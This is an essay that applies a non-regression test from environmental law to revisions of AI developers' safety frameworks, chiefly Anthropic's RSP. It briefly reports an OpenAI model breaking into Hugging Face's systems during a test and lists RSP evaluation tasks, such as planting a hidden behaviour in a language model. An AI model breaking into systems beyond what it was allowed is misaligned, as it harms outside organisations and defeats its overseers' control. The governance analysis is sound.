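# Applying a Non-Regression Test Retrospectively to Revisions of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

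## Safety frameworks, their revisions and the idea of non-regression

A safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and which safeguards it will apply once a model has them. These frameworks cover frontier models, the most capable of their time, and severe harms such as an attack with a biological weapon. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the governance institute GovAI, reports that eleven companies besides Anthropic had adopted something similar by early 2026.

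All three developers have since revised their frameworks, Anthropic eight times. A non-regression test checks whether a revised text requires at least as much protection as the text it replaces. Applying it retrospectively means comparing revisions that are already public with an earlier version, called the baseline. The idea comes from environmental law, where lawyers have argued for years about what counts as a step backwards.

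### An if-then commitment at work

Much of a safety framework consists of conditional promises. If a model reaches a specified level of ability (a capability threshold), the developer will put certain safeguards in place and hold the model back until they are ready. A safeguard can be any measure that lowers risk, such as a filter against misuse, better security, more testing, or a halt in development.

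OpenAI's rule on cyberattacks is a useful example because a model has crossed one of its thresholds. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A model counts as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) repeats both conditions.

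On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that its upcoming model Astra might have reached this level, and on 1 September it confirmed the rating, the first time it had called any model Critical. Meanwhile it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and paused one large training run until 28 August. It isolated the environments in which its models run code, widened its monitoring and trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. The delay was a response both to the threshold and to an incident in which one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Once OpenAI judged the new safeguards sufficient, it went ahead with plans for release.

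Two features of this episode matter for any comparison of texts. First, safeguards cost money, so a developer has a standing reason to want lighter obligations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for the new monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the models it covers. Second, the developer judges for itself whether it has met its obligations. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership decides, and both have considerable discretion in interpreting a phrase like "sufficiently minimized".

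Anthropic's commitment had the same if-then structure but was more sweeping. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless Anthropic's safeguards would keep the risk below acceptable levels.

### Four terms

The developers chose different names for the parts of their frameworks, and the names are easy to confuse.

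An AI Safety Level (ASL) is one of Anthropic's numbered sets of safeguards, with higher numbers for stricter measures. ASL-3 is the highest that Anthropic has defined in detail. It includes classifiers (smaller programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), controls on which trusted users may bypass the classifiers, rewards for people who find ways around them, and a list of security measures. In the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), "ASL" also applied to the models themselves.

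Google DeepMind calls a capability threshold a Critical Capability Level (CCL). Although its name also contains the word "level", an ASL is a set of safeguards, not a capability.

OpenAI's framework requires evaluations and sets thresholds in risk areas it calls Tracked Categories. Since April 2025 there have been three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

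RAND, an American research organisation outside the industry, developed the RAND Security Levels (SL), a five-step scale of how strong an attacker a developer's protection of model weights can resist. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters. Williams and Freund describe SL4 as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, considers standards as high as SL5 not currently possible. Because the scale is independent of any one framework, a move between levels is one of the few changes that a reader can express as a number.

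### The published versions

The dates below for Anthropic come from the changelog at the end of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The date for the later OpenAI text comes from *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the dates for the Frontier Safety Framework come from the list Google DeepMind keeps on its website.

| Year | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework |
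|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.0 (19 September) | Beta (December) | |
| 2024 | 2.0 (15 October) | | 1.0 (17 May) |
| 2025 | 2.1 (31 March), 2.2 (14 May) | 2 (15 April) | 2.0 (4 February), 3.0 (22 September) |
| 2026 | 3.0 (24 February), 3.1 (2 April), 3.2 (29 April), 3.3 (26 May), 3.4 (8 July) | | 3.1 (17 April) |

That makes fifteen texts and twelve revisions, and the revisions vary widely in size. Version 2.2 of the RSP amended a footnote, while Anthropic calls version 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite. Anthropic's page for the policy still listed version 3.4 as the latest on 2 December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

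On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring monitoring, alignment work and security together across training and deployment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported this as a rewrite, but no third version appears to have followed by early December. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with a new model on 17 November, still sorts its results by Tracked Category and by the High and Critical levels. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on its website a day later, describes the company's current safeguards but does not replace the 2025 framework.

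OpenAI also has a document with a confusingly similar name, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. It explains how OpenAI's practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union, and OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. Anthropic likewise keeps a separate compliance document for its statutory duties, and neither company's compliance document belongs in the table.

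### Non-regression in environmental law

A parliament can normally repeal whatever an earlier parliament enacted. Around 2010, some environmental lawyers began to argue for an exception. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) set up a group of legal experts on the subject in August 2010. *Non-regression in environmental law* (2012), by the French law professor Michel Prieur, one of the leading advocates, argues that states must not lower the level of environmental protection they have already reached.

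The obvious objection to non-regression is that it is undemocratic, because it binds later generations. Thomas Paine held that no generation may do this, and a French draft declaration of rights of 1793 included the same principle. Prieur replies that a parliament that repeals environmental rules subjects its successors to its will in a way that keeping the rules would not, because it leaves them a more degraded environment. Prieur also argues from human rights law. In 1990 the United Nations committee on economic, social and cultural rights condemned "deliberately retrogressive measures", and Prieur reasons that if a healthy environment is a human right too, the same rule should protect it.

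Prieur observes that governments seldom announce backsliding, because they fear the public response. Instead, they simplify a procedure in a way that removes a public right to be heard, or they amend a rule until it has little effect. The non-regression principle, as Prieur states it, still allows the law to change. States may take a species off the protected list when it is no longer endangered, and they may lift the ban on a pollutant when research shows it to be harmless. Prieur asks whoever proposes a change to demonstrate, in a special chapter of the bill's impact study and with suitable indicators, that protection does not fall.

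The principle has never been generally accepted. At the Rio+20 conference in 2012, the Group of 77 developing countries and China proposed including it in the final declaration. The United States, Japan and Canada objected, and Brazil, which presided, had the phrase withdrawn. The governments agreed instead that it was critical not to "backtrack" from their earlier commitment. Prieur holds that this means the same thing, but that seems a generous reading, since the stronger term had just been removed.

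Trade and investment treaties have an older version of the idea, with a different motive. When the United States, Canada and Mexico signed the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1992, Americans feared that factories would move to wherever environmental rules were weakest. The agreement therefore included a clause against relaxing such rules to attract investment. *An International Law Principle of Non-Regression from Environmental Protections* (Mitchell and Munro, 2023) reports that more than 150 states have accepted a clause of this type in at least one investment treaty. Most of these clauses apply only if a change both weakens an environmental law and serves to encourage investment.

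Mitchell and Munro compare non-regression clauses in investment, trade and environmental law and find the same gap in all three. The drafters may leave open how to identify and measure a regression, and how to balance environmental protection against other legitimate aims. Ontario's outright repeal of its emissions trading scheme is an easy case, since hardly anyone would dispute that it lowered protection. Spain's is harder, because it kept a renewable energy scheme but cut the guaranteed prices it paid to producers, during an economic crisis and to avoid defaulting on its public debt. Mitchell and Munro consider this a derogation on its face, though the motive was fiscal. When they wrote, no investor had brought a claim directly under a non-regression clause, so arbitrators had not had to work out a method for such claims.

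The gap is wider for AI safety frameworks. Environmental lawyers can at least use a measurable quantity, such as the concentration of a pollutant in a river or the number of animals left. Most commitments in a safety framework can't be measured this way, and two versions may divide up the risks differently. A non-regression test for these frameworks has to specify in advance what it compares and how it treats a revision that strengthens some commitments and weakens others.

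### Living documents

A more basic difference from a treaty is that the frameworks began as voluntary documents, and the companies that wrote them reserved the right to change them. Anthropic writes in the current RSP that it always intended the policy to be a "living document". The claim is made in hindsight, but the 2023 text supports it, since Williams and Freund count regular updates among its original commitments. OpenAI also called its framework a "living document" in 2025, and Google DeepMind expects to keep developing its framework as it identifies new risks.

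Anthropic has a set procedure for revising its policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose a change. The board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that takes part in the company's governance. Anthropic then publishes the new text, with a record of the changes, by the day it takes effect.

A developer that lowers a commitment in this way is using a power it had publicly disclosed. If its revision fails a test applied years later, the failure is a finding about what the new text requires. It does not show that the developer broke a promise, because the developers never promised in general not to weaken their frameworks. Anthropic has made a narrower promise in the current RSP, where it undertakes to keep its existing ASL-3 protections, or measures "equally or more robust", in place over time. This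 is a small non-regression clause, although Anthropic can amend it like any other part of the document.

The comparison is still worth making, mainly because other people have built on these texts. Williams and Freund point out that lawmakers used such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. In October 2024, Anthropic described its goal as offering an example that others might draw on (Anthropic, 2026), and many companies did model their frameworks on the RSP. Others can also build on a weaker text. Williams and Freund worry that rivals will use the 2026 rewrite as an excuse to lower their own commitments without adding anything in return. They also report that some people who had taken Anthropic's earlier undertaking to pause as binding now trust its commitments less.

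Another reason is that developers write the first account of every revision themselves and present it as an improvement. OpenAI described its 2025 changes as "targeted improvements" with a "sharper focus", and Anthropic introduced its 2024 rewrite as "more flexible and nuanced". Some of these changes did add protection. Anthropic's changelog also records several commitments the company dropped, and the company publishes marked-up comparisons for most of its versions. Still, Prieur's remark about governments also applies to companies, and a reader who wants to know whether protection fell has to compare the old clause with the new one.

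One objection is that such scrutiny punishes candour, since a developer that expects criticism for every withdrawn promise may promise less. Williams and Freund think it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments that nobody will follow. Their opinion of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite was rather negative at first and became more positive as they looked at what the company had added, but they did not change their minds about which commitments had become weaker.

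## How the test works

A safety framework deals mostly with situations that have not arisen yet. A reader can compare two versions exactly by treating each as a rule that assigns required safeguards to situations. A situation combines a capability level in some risk area with a setting, such as training, internal use or public release. The setting matters because a framework may require different safeguards in different settings, as OpenAI's does for High and Critical models.

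Write *F*(*s*) for the safeguards that a framework requires in situation *s*. A revision passes the non-regression test if, for every situation *s*,

*F*(*s*) in the new text ≥ *F*(*s*) in the old text,

where "≥" means "at least as strict as". One set of safeguards is at least as strict as another if it includes every measure in the other set, or a stronger version of that measure.

The definition compares what the versions require rather than how they are worded. A developer can delete a paragraph without lowering protection if another paragraph requires the same thing. It can also lower protection while leaving a sentence untouched, by changing a definition the sentence depends on. The test does not cover whether the developer keeps its promises or which of several earlier versions should be the baseline.

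### Why many revisions cannot be ranked

Two rules cannot always be ranked by strictness. If the new text is stricter in one situation and laxer in another, neither version is at least as strict everywhere. The same thing can happen within a single situation. Suppose the old text required strong security for model weights and a basic misuse filter, while the new one requires basic security and a strong filter. Neither set of safeguards includes the other. Mathematicians call a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked a partial ordering.

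Clean rankings become rarer as a comparison adds dimensions. If each of seven dimensions rose or fell at random, only 2 of the 128 possible combinations would have all seven moving the same way. Real changes are less random, since a developer tightening its policy will probably tighten several parts at once, but clean rankings are still rare in practice. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By Zhu's counts, eleven of the twelve revisions weakened some commitments and strengthened others. The exception was a ten-day-old draft by xAI, the company behind the Grok models, in which only one commitment changed, and it was weakened.

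### What to compare

Seven dimensions cover most of what a revision can change: the risks covered, the height of the thresholds, the strength of the safeguards, the frequency and rigour of testing, what happens when safeguards are missing, how binding the wording is, and outside oversight.

If a developer drops a risk area, the new text requires nothing in any situation in that area, which is the largest fall the definition allows. Coverage also includes the search for risks that nobody has listed yet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria and gave nine of them 0% for commitments to look for unknown risks.

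Raising a threshold weakens a framework, because the stronger safeguards then start later. A revision can also replace a numerical threshold with general criteria. Before June 2026, xAI's condition for deploying a model was a dishonesty rate below 50% on the MASK test. According to Zhu, the next version of xAI's framework has only general criteria for acceptable risk.

Some safeguards are easier to compare than others. Stelling and colleagues took the best score any developer had reached on each criterion and combined them. The result was 74% for containment measures, such as information security, but only 40% for deployment safeguards, such as those against misuse. They suggest that security teams can borrow established protocols from cybersecurity, while nothing as precise exists for misuse. A reader can therefore often tell whether protection of the model's weights has weakened, but much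 less often whether its misuse filters have.

Testing matters because a safeguard takes effect only once the developer knows that a model has crossed the threshold. If a developer tests once a year instead of every three months, a model can stay above a threshold for longer without anyone noticing, even though the threshold has not changed. Naver, a South Korean internet company, used to aim for quarterly evaluations, and for earlier ones if performance had risen sixfold. It later replaced this schedule with assessments before and after launch, a change that Zhu classifies as a weakening.

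Frameworks also differ in what happens when a model is dangerous and the safeguards are not ready. Meta's earlier text ruled out releasing a model that Meta rated as high-risk. Its 2026 text allows release if Meta has strong additional evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level.

Zhu sorts verbs into four ranks. The highest includes "must", "will" and plain statements of what the company does. "Intend to" and "aim to" come second, "may" and "consider" third, and "recommend" last. A clause saying that a developer "may" apply a safeguard strictly requires nothing, because a developer that declines has also complied. Changing one verb can therefore remove a requirement without changing the description of the safeguard. Zhu treats a list that follows "including" as part of the commitment, so dropping an item counts as a change, but treats a list that follows "for example"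 as only an illustration.

Without outside oversight, nobody but the developer can check that it has kept its commitments, though oversight does not by itself make a model safer. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside specialists test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give such specialists unredacted copies of its publications, so Stelling and colleagues lowered its scores on three criteria.

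The result can depend on the unit of measurement even within one dimension. Mitchell and Munro describe an Australian law that set a 2020 target for renewable electricity both as 20% of supply and as 41,000 gigawatt-hours. When demand turned out lower than forecast, Australia cut the gigawatt-hour target to 33,000 and kept the 20% target. Protection fell in gigawatt-hours but not as a share of supply. A developer that rescales its capability tests could create the same ambiguity, so a reader should choose the unit before looking at the result.

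Zhu lists every commitment in the old version, looks for the passage in the new version that governs the same matter, and then searches the new version for commitments that had no predecessor. This is laborious, but the developer's own summary of its changes is no substitute. In the eight revisions that came with such a summary, Zhu found 392 substantive changes. For 64% of them, a reader could not have learned from the summary alone that the commitment had changed in that direction. The figure was 70% for weakened commitments and 52% for strengthened ones.

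### Three readings

A revision fails under this definition if it lowers anything. Whether that is too strict depends on the test's purpose, and the test has three defensible readings.

Under the **clause-by-clause reading**, a revision fails if it weakens even one commitment. The best argument for this reading is that a general improvement does not replace a specific protection. The Office for Environmental Protection (OEP), a statutory watchdog that holds the British government to its environmental commitments, made this argument about a planning bill. With narrow exceptions, existing law allowed a development near a protected wildlife site only if the authority had established, beyond reasonable scientific doubt, that it would not harm the site's integrity. The bill would have allowed development if conservation measures, possibly elsewhere, were "likely" to outweigh the damage. The OEP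 called this a regression in its letter *Planning and Infrastructure Bill* (May 2025) and warned that a site could even be destroyed on the basis of compensation elsewhere. The argument also applies to AI, since better defences against cyberattacks do not protect people from a biological weapon. This reading is also the easiest for outsiders to apply, because they need not decide how much each commitment is worth.

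Almost every revision fails the test, even allowing for some classification errors, so the test cannot distinguish a minor edit from a serious retreat. All twelve revisions in Zhu's sample weakened or removed at least one commitment, or moved it out of the framework, and 75% of the changes to existing commitments were of these kinds. Zhu's method favours this result because it counts a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and laxer in another, but excluding these cases lowers the share only to 70%. Language models did the first round of coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently, though repeated runs agreed closely on the direction of change.

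Under the **overall reading**, gains may offset losses and only the net change counts. Section 156 of the UK's *Levelling-up and Regeneration Act 2023* works this way. It lets ministers make certain regulations only if they are satisfied that the "overall level of environmental protection" will not be lower than when the Act was passed. The argument for this reading is that people want less risk, rather than the preservation of particular clauses. A developer that drops a redundant test and greatly improves its security has made everyone safer, yet it would fail a clause-by-clause comparison. By Zhu's count, Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments, strengthened 13, and weakened or removed 11.

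But netting requires a common scale. One of Meta's 11 was the rule against releasing high-risk models, and the count doesn't show how many of the 57 additions would make up for that. The OEP's *Written Evidence from the Office for Environmental Protection* (2022) raised the same difficulty about the draft of section 156, which would allow declines in some areas in exchange for improvements in others. Comparing the two was likely to be subjective, for instance when weighing effects on people now against effects on future generations. FTB Chambers' *Habitats Protections Under Fire* (2023), by the barrister Stephanie Bruce-Smith, adds that a minister's judgement about an overall level may be hard to challenge in court.

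The planning bill shows how far the two readings can diverge. The government amended it in July 2025, and the OEP (2025) then said that "in the round" a gain for both nature and the economy was more likely. In November a minister, Baroness Taylor (2025, in *Planning*), told Parliament that the disputed part "will not reduce overall levels of environmental protection". The amendments partly explain why her statement differs from the OEP's letter in May. The other reason is that the OEP had looked at the safeguards for particular sites, while the minister was describing overall protection.

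A reader could compare both versions on one scale by scoring them with the same criteria and weights, using a system like that of Stelling and colleagues. However, the weights would still be a matter of judgement, and the scores show whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A stated limit on risk, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm, would be a better scale because a reader could see directly whether the limit had changed. All twelve developers scored below 25% for defining such a limit.

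Under the **justified reading**, a developer may weaken a commitment if it gives adequate reasons. *Commentary on Strasbourg Principle no. 32 (iv)* (Sulyok, 2023) explains how Hungary's Constitutional Court has taken this approach for almost thirty years. The court first compares the old and new rules and asks whether protection has become less effective in practice. It objects to reforms that formally keep a power but make its use unlikely, and it applies the same standard to procedures as to substantive limits. If protection has fallen, the court asks whether the change serves a competing human right or constitutional goal, and whether it goes further than necessary. Simplifying bureaucracy is not a legitimate aim. On this basis, the court struck down an exemption from noise limits for a Formula 1 track and blocked the abolition of permits for household wells.

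This reading is attractive because it lets a developer act on what it learns. A developer may find that a test it promised does not measure anything useful, and holding it to that test forever would be perverse. Most non-regression clauses in trade and investment treaties do not allow for this because, according to Mitchell and Munro, they apply regardless of a government's reasons. In human rights law, by contrast, a state may weaken protections if it proves that it considered the alternatives carefully.

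This approach is hard to transfer to AI companies because they have no constitutional court. The developer writes both the new text and the reasons for it, and a skilful writer can justify most changes. Stelling and colleagues make the more modest point that outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening if the developer gives no reasons. Deciding what makes reasons adequate is itself difficult, and even good reasons do not restore the lost protection. A revision that passes on this reading may still leave people less safe than the old text would have.

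### Four verdicts

A revision **passes** if it weakens no commitment and **fails** if it reduces protection. It is **mixed** if it strengthens some commitments and weakens others, and these changes can't be compared on a common scale. It is **undetermined** if the text is too vague to tell.

The definition also applies to vague clauses, which are compatible with a range of protection levels in a given situation rather than requiring exactly one. Suppose the old text required security level 3 and the new one requires "appropriate" security, which a reasonable reader could take to mean anything from level 2 to level 4. That range extends both below and above the old requirement, so the verdict is undetermined. If the range ran from 3 to 5, the revision would pass despite the vague wording, and if it ran from 1 to 2, it would fail. A stricter reader might count only the bottom of the range,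 reasoning that a developer can be held to no more than that, and would therefore fail the change from level 3 to "appropriate" security.

The readings lead to different verdicts on the same findings:

| What the comparison finds | Clause-by-clause | Overall | Justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fell | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Something fell, nothing rose | Fails | Fails | Passes with adequate reasons, otherwise fails |
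| Some rose and some fell, with a common scale | Fails | Passes or fails on the net change | Passes with adequate reasons, otherwise fails |
| Some rose and some fell, without a common scale | Fails | Mixed | Passes with adequate reasons, otherwise fails |
| Too vague to tell whether anything fell | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |

If the test is applied clause by clause, a single clear loss is enough for a revision to fail, even if the rest of the text is vague.

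### An invented example

A hypothetical framework measures capability on a scale from 0 to 100 and sets RAND Security Levels for protecting model weights. The old text requires level 3 at a capability of 40 or above. The new text requires level 4, but only at 60 or above. Below its own threshold, each text requires level 2.

| Capability of the model | Old text | New text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
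| Below 40 | Level 2 | Level 2 | 0 |
| 40 to 59 | Level 3 | Level 2 | −1 |
| 60 and above | Level 3 | Level 4 | +1 |

The revision fails the clause-by-clause reading of the test because a model at 50 would get weaker protection than before. It passes the justified reading only if the developer has an adequate reason for the gap between 40 and 59, such as evidence that models in that range cannot do the harm that level 3 was meant to prevent.

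The overall reading needs a forecast. Say the next model has a 50% chance of landing between 40 and 59, a 20% chance of reaching 60 or more, and a 30% chance of staying below 40. The expected change in protection is then

0.5 × (−1) + 0.2 × (+1) + 0.3 × 0 = −0.3 levels,

and the revision fails. With the first two chances swapped, the expected change is +0.3 levels and the same revision passes. The verdict thus turns on a forecast about a model that does not exist yet, and the people best placed to make that forecast work for the developer.

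The calculation also treats all steps on the security scale as equal, although the levels only rank attackers by strength. The step from level 3 to level 4, which is supposed to stop theft by states, could be worth much more than the step from 2 to 3. If it is worth *k* times as much, the expected change under the original forecast becomes −0.5 + 0.2*k*, which is positive when *k* exceeds 2.5. Under the swapped forecast it becomes −0.2 + 0.5*k*, which is positive when *k* exceeds 0.4. The favourable verdict under the swapped forecast is therefore more robust than the unfavourable one under the original, because it would hold even if the upper step were worth only half as much as the lower one. A reader who cannot estimate *k* should call the revision mixed under the original forecast.

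A thief could presumably also do more damage with a model at 70 than with one at 50, so a level of protection matters more at the top of the scale. This factor multiplies with the previous one. If the upper step is worth 1.6 times as much and the harm it guards against is 1.6 times as great, the combined weight is 2.56, just enough to turn the original failure into a pass. Both figures seem plausible, and nobody could measure either to within 10%.

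Finally, the forecast covers only the next model. If capabilities keep growing, most later models will be above 60, so a longer forecast would favor the new text more. But a model at 50 comes first, with level 2 security, and if its weights are stolen, the developer cannot recall them.

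## Specific measures replaced by general standards: Anthropic's 2024 rewrite

Anthropic's first revision of its RSP, version 2.0 of 15 October 2024, removed many of the numbers in the original. In version 1.0 the company fixed a testing interval, a safety margin, a pass mark and a long list of security measures. In version 2.0 it more often describes what it will have to show and leaves the method open. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) presents this as a refinement that keeps the core commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Both versions contain that commitment, so the comparison depends on the clauses that determine when a model needs stronger safeguards and what those safeguards are.

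In the table, "effective compute" means training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

| Subject | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular testing | Every 3 months | After 6 months of accumulated improvements | Fell |
| Autonomous replication | Passing half the test tasks triggers ASL-3 | Reaching a checkpoint triggers more testing | Fell |
| Cyberattacks | A substantial increase in risk triggers ASL-3 | Ongoing assessment, no threshold | Fell |
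| Copying a model through mass queries | Monitoring at ASL-2 | No requirement at ASL-2 | Fell |
| Theft of weights by states | Must be expensive at ASL-3 | Targeted attacks are out of scope at ASL-3 | Fell |
| Financial planning for a pause | Required | No requirement | Fell |
| Safety margin in tests | Sixfold, as an aim | Informal forecasts | Cannot be ranked |
| Effort to bring out a model's abilities | Up to 1% of training cost | Whatever a realistic attacker could manage | Cannot be ranked |
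| ASL-3 safeguards | Detailed measures | Outcomes to demonstrate | Cannot be ranked |
| Safeguards not ready | Pause, no new customers | Interim measures, or withdrawal of the model | Cannot be ranked |
| Burden of proof | Test results trigger safeguards | Anthropic must show that a model is below the threshold | Rose |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tentative sketch | Threshold with at least ASL-3 security | Rose slightly |
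| Internal review | Test results go to the board | Written reports, with criticism from staff | Rose |
| Outside review | Expert testers at ASL-3 | Expert input and a yearly compliance review | Rose |

### Testing intervals and the safety margin

Under version 1.0, Anthropic tested a model after every fourfold rise in effective compute. It also tested every three months, because fine-tuning and better tools can make a finished model more capable. The tests were supposed to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. If the danger began at 600 units, for example, the tests would give a warning from 100 units upward. A model at 99 units would pass, but its next test would come by 396, well short of 600. The sixfold margin was larger than the fourfold interval so that training could safely continue while the evaluators worked.

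Version 2.0 keeps the fourfold rule, doubles the three months to six and drops the sixfold margin. These changes make each other worse. In a footnote to version 2.0, Anthropic estimates that between 2018 and 2024 effective compute at the frontier grew about 35-fold a year: 4.2-fold from more computation, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and threefold from improvements after training. At that rate it grows

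35^(1/4) ≈ 2.4-fold in three months, and 35^(1/2) ≈ 5.9-fold in six.

A sixfold margin easily covers 2.4-fold growth but barely covers 5.9-fold growth. The fourfold rule would not trigger an earlier test, because computation and better algorithms alone would produce only about 3.4-fold growth in six months. These estimates are rough, particularly for improvements after training, and a single developer's models improve in jumps. Still, a developer that tests half as often needs a larger margin, and Anthropic removed its numerical margin altogether.

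Six months is not a firm limit either. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety commitments, objects to the word "routinely". Anthropic promises to check routinely whether a full assessment is due, but does not say how often. If it checked after five and a half months and again after seven and a half, it would start the full assessment six weeks late. The assessment should "ideally" take no more than about a month. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy does mean at least every six months, and Stein-Perlman accepted that this was surely the intention. He also thought six months acceptable for now, but not once models are closer to being dangerous and progress is faster.

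The 1% rule concerned elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do through further training, better prompts or extra tools. Under version 1.0, a model belonged at ASL-3 if it could do something dangerous after additional work costing less than 1% of its total training cost. The test in version 2.0 is based instead on what researchers can elicit with resources that allow a comparison with realistic attackers. This could be stricter or laxer than the old rule, depending on the model and the attacker. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the old limit would be $1 million, which is more than many criminals could spend but less than a rich group might. That limit would also rise as training became more expensive, even if attackers' budgets did not.

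### The first year under the policy

Along with the new text, Anthropic published a review of its compliance with the old one, which listed four shortfalls. Anthropic had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without updating the policy. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. And in one risk area, Anthropic had relied on observation and rough predictions instead of designing its evaluations to establish the sixfold margin, which its techniques could not predict with confidence.

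Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk. Stein-Perlman disputed one part of that judgment, that Anthropic had probably not underestimated its models by much. He quoted Anthropic's own evaluation report on Claude 3, in which the company expected that it had "substantially under-elicited" the model's capabilities. The employee then clarified that the underestimate was significant but didn't matter because the model was far enough from the thresholds, which Stein-Perlman also believed.

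Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility in its policies and better tracking of compliance. A three-day delay is a poor reason to extend the testing interval from three months to six, since a short grace period would have solved the problem. Anthropic's better argument is that testing every three months led teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness. That is plausible, and one good test every six months may well catch more than two hurried ones. But Anthropic could have kept a quick check every three months and added a thorough one every six.

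Anthropic's wording does not support the argument that a sixfold margin nobody could establish still protected people by requiring a pause. Anthropic wrote that it had "aimed" for the margin, a verb from the second of Zhu's four ranks, and it continued training without establishing it. The argument relies on version 1.0, in which Anthropic committed to pause whenever its ability to build larger models outstripped its ability to comply with the safety procedures. If the margin was one of those procedures, a developer unable to establish it would have to stop, making it the strictest requirement in the document.

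The number was probably little better than careful guesswork as a safety margin, but it was more useful as a standard of comparison. Anthropic's reviewers could report a shortfall because the policy named a figure, whereas the same evaluations would probably have satisfied version 2.0. Removing the figure deprived outsiders of a means of checking, even if it changed little about how much room Anthropic left in practice.

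### From a pass mark to a written case

Version 1.0 contained one threshold that an outsider could almost have applied. The appendix described five tasks, each meant to take a human expert two to eight hours. They included writing a simple computer worm, adding a hidden behaviour to an open-source language model, and setting up a fake copy of Anthropic's service to steal access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, each costing up to about $1,000. A model that passed half the tasks needed ASL-3 safeguards.

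This was a cautious rule, because a model that succeeded on only one try in ten would probably have triggered ASL-3. Such a model has a 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65% chance of passing any given task and, if the tasks are independent, about a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five.

The rule was less fixed than it looked, because the main text defined the threshold by "the tasks listed" in the appendix, but the appendix described those tasks as examples and placeholders that would almost certainly change. Stein-Perlman had publicly accused Anthropic of treating the threshold as only a warning line, but withdrew the accusation after discussing the wording with other readers. Version 1.0 had no published tests for biological or cyber misuse.

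In version 2.0, Anthropic staff instead compile a Capability Report arguing that the model is far enough below each threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the argument succeeds. If they approve deployment, they send the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before it goes ahead. If Anthropic cannot make the case, it must act as though the model had crossed the threshold. This reverses the burden of proof from version 1.0, which required new safeguards only if a test showed that the model had crossed a threshold, so a poor test meant no new safeguards. A poor test should now count against the developer, because it leaves the case unproven.

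The weakness is that the people who judge the case also run the company. A critic commenting on the 2024 LessWrong post of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* called the change "strictly worse" because it replaced predefined tests with the judgement of executives who have strong reasons to release models. Another reader answered that the old policy had not fully specified its tests either, and that the chief executive could only approve or reject a case that staff had already made. The critic withdrew those two points but maintained that the old triggers had at least aimed to be objective. Version 1.0 also let Anthropic declare a triggered test too cautious and write a new one, but only after the board approved an update to the policy. Anthropic says it gave up that check because its best tests change too often for the board to approve them in advance.

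The rewrite also turned the autonomy threshold into a checkpoint. A model that can do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks on its own no longer triggers ASL-3. Instead, Anthropic commits to testing it further and says it will "aim" to have met the ASL-3 security standard, or be close to it, by the time a model reaches the checkpoint. In the changelog, Anthropic says it no longer believes these abilities call for ASL-3 and had originally chosen them to have some threshold while it studied the threats. Anthropic thus gives a reason for the change but no evidence to support it.

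The new threshold for AI research appears to make up for this loss. A model reaches it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or by dramatically speeding up progress. Anthropic defines a dramatic speedup as two years' worth of growth in effective compute within one year, or about 35² ≈ 1,000-fold. Stein-Perlman calculated that if compute grew at its usual pace, meeting this high bar would require all other progress to run 2.7 times as fast as before, not just twice as fast. Anthropic has revised the threshold several times since.

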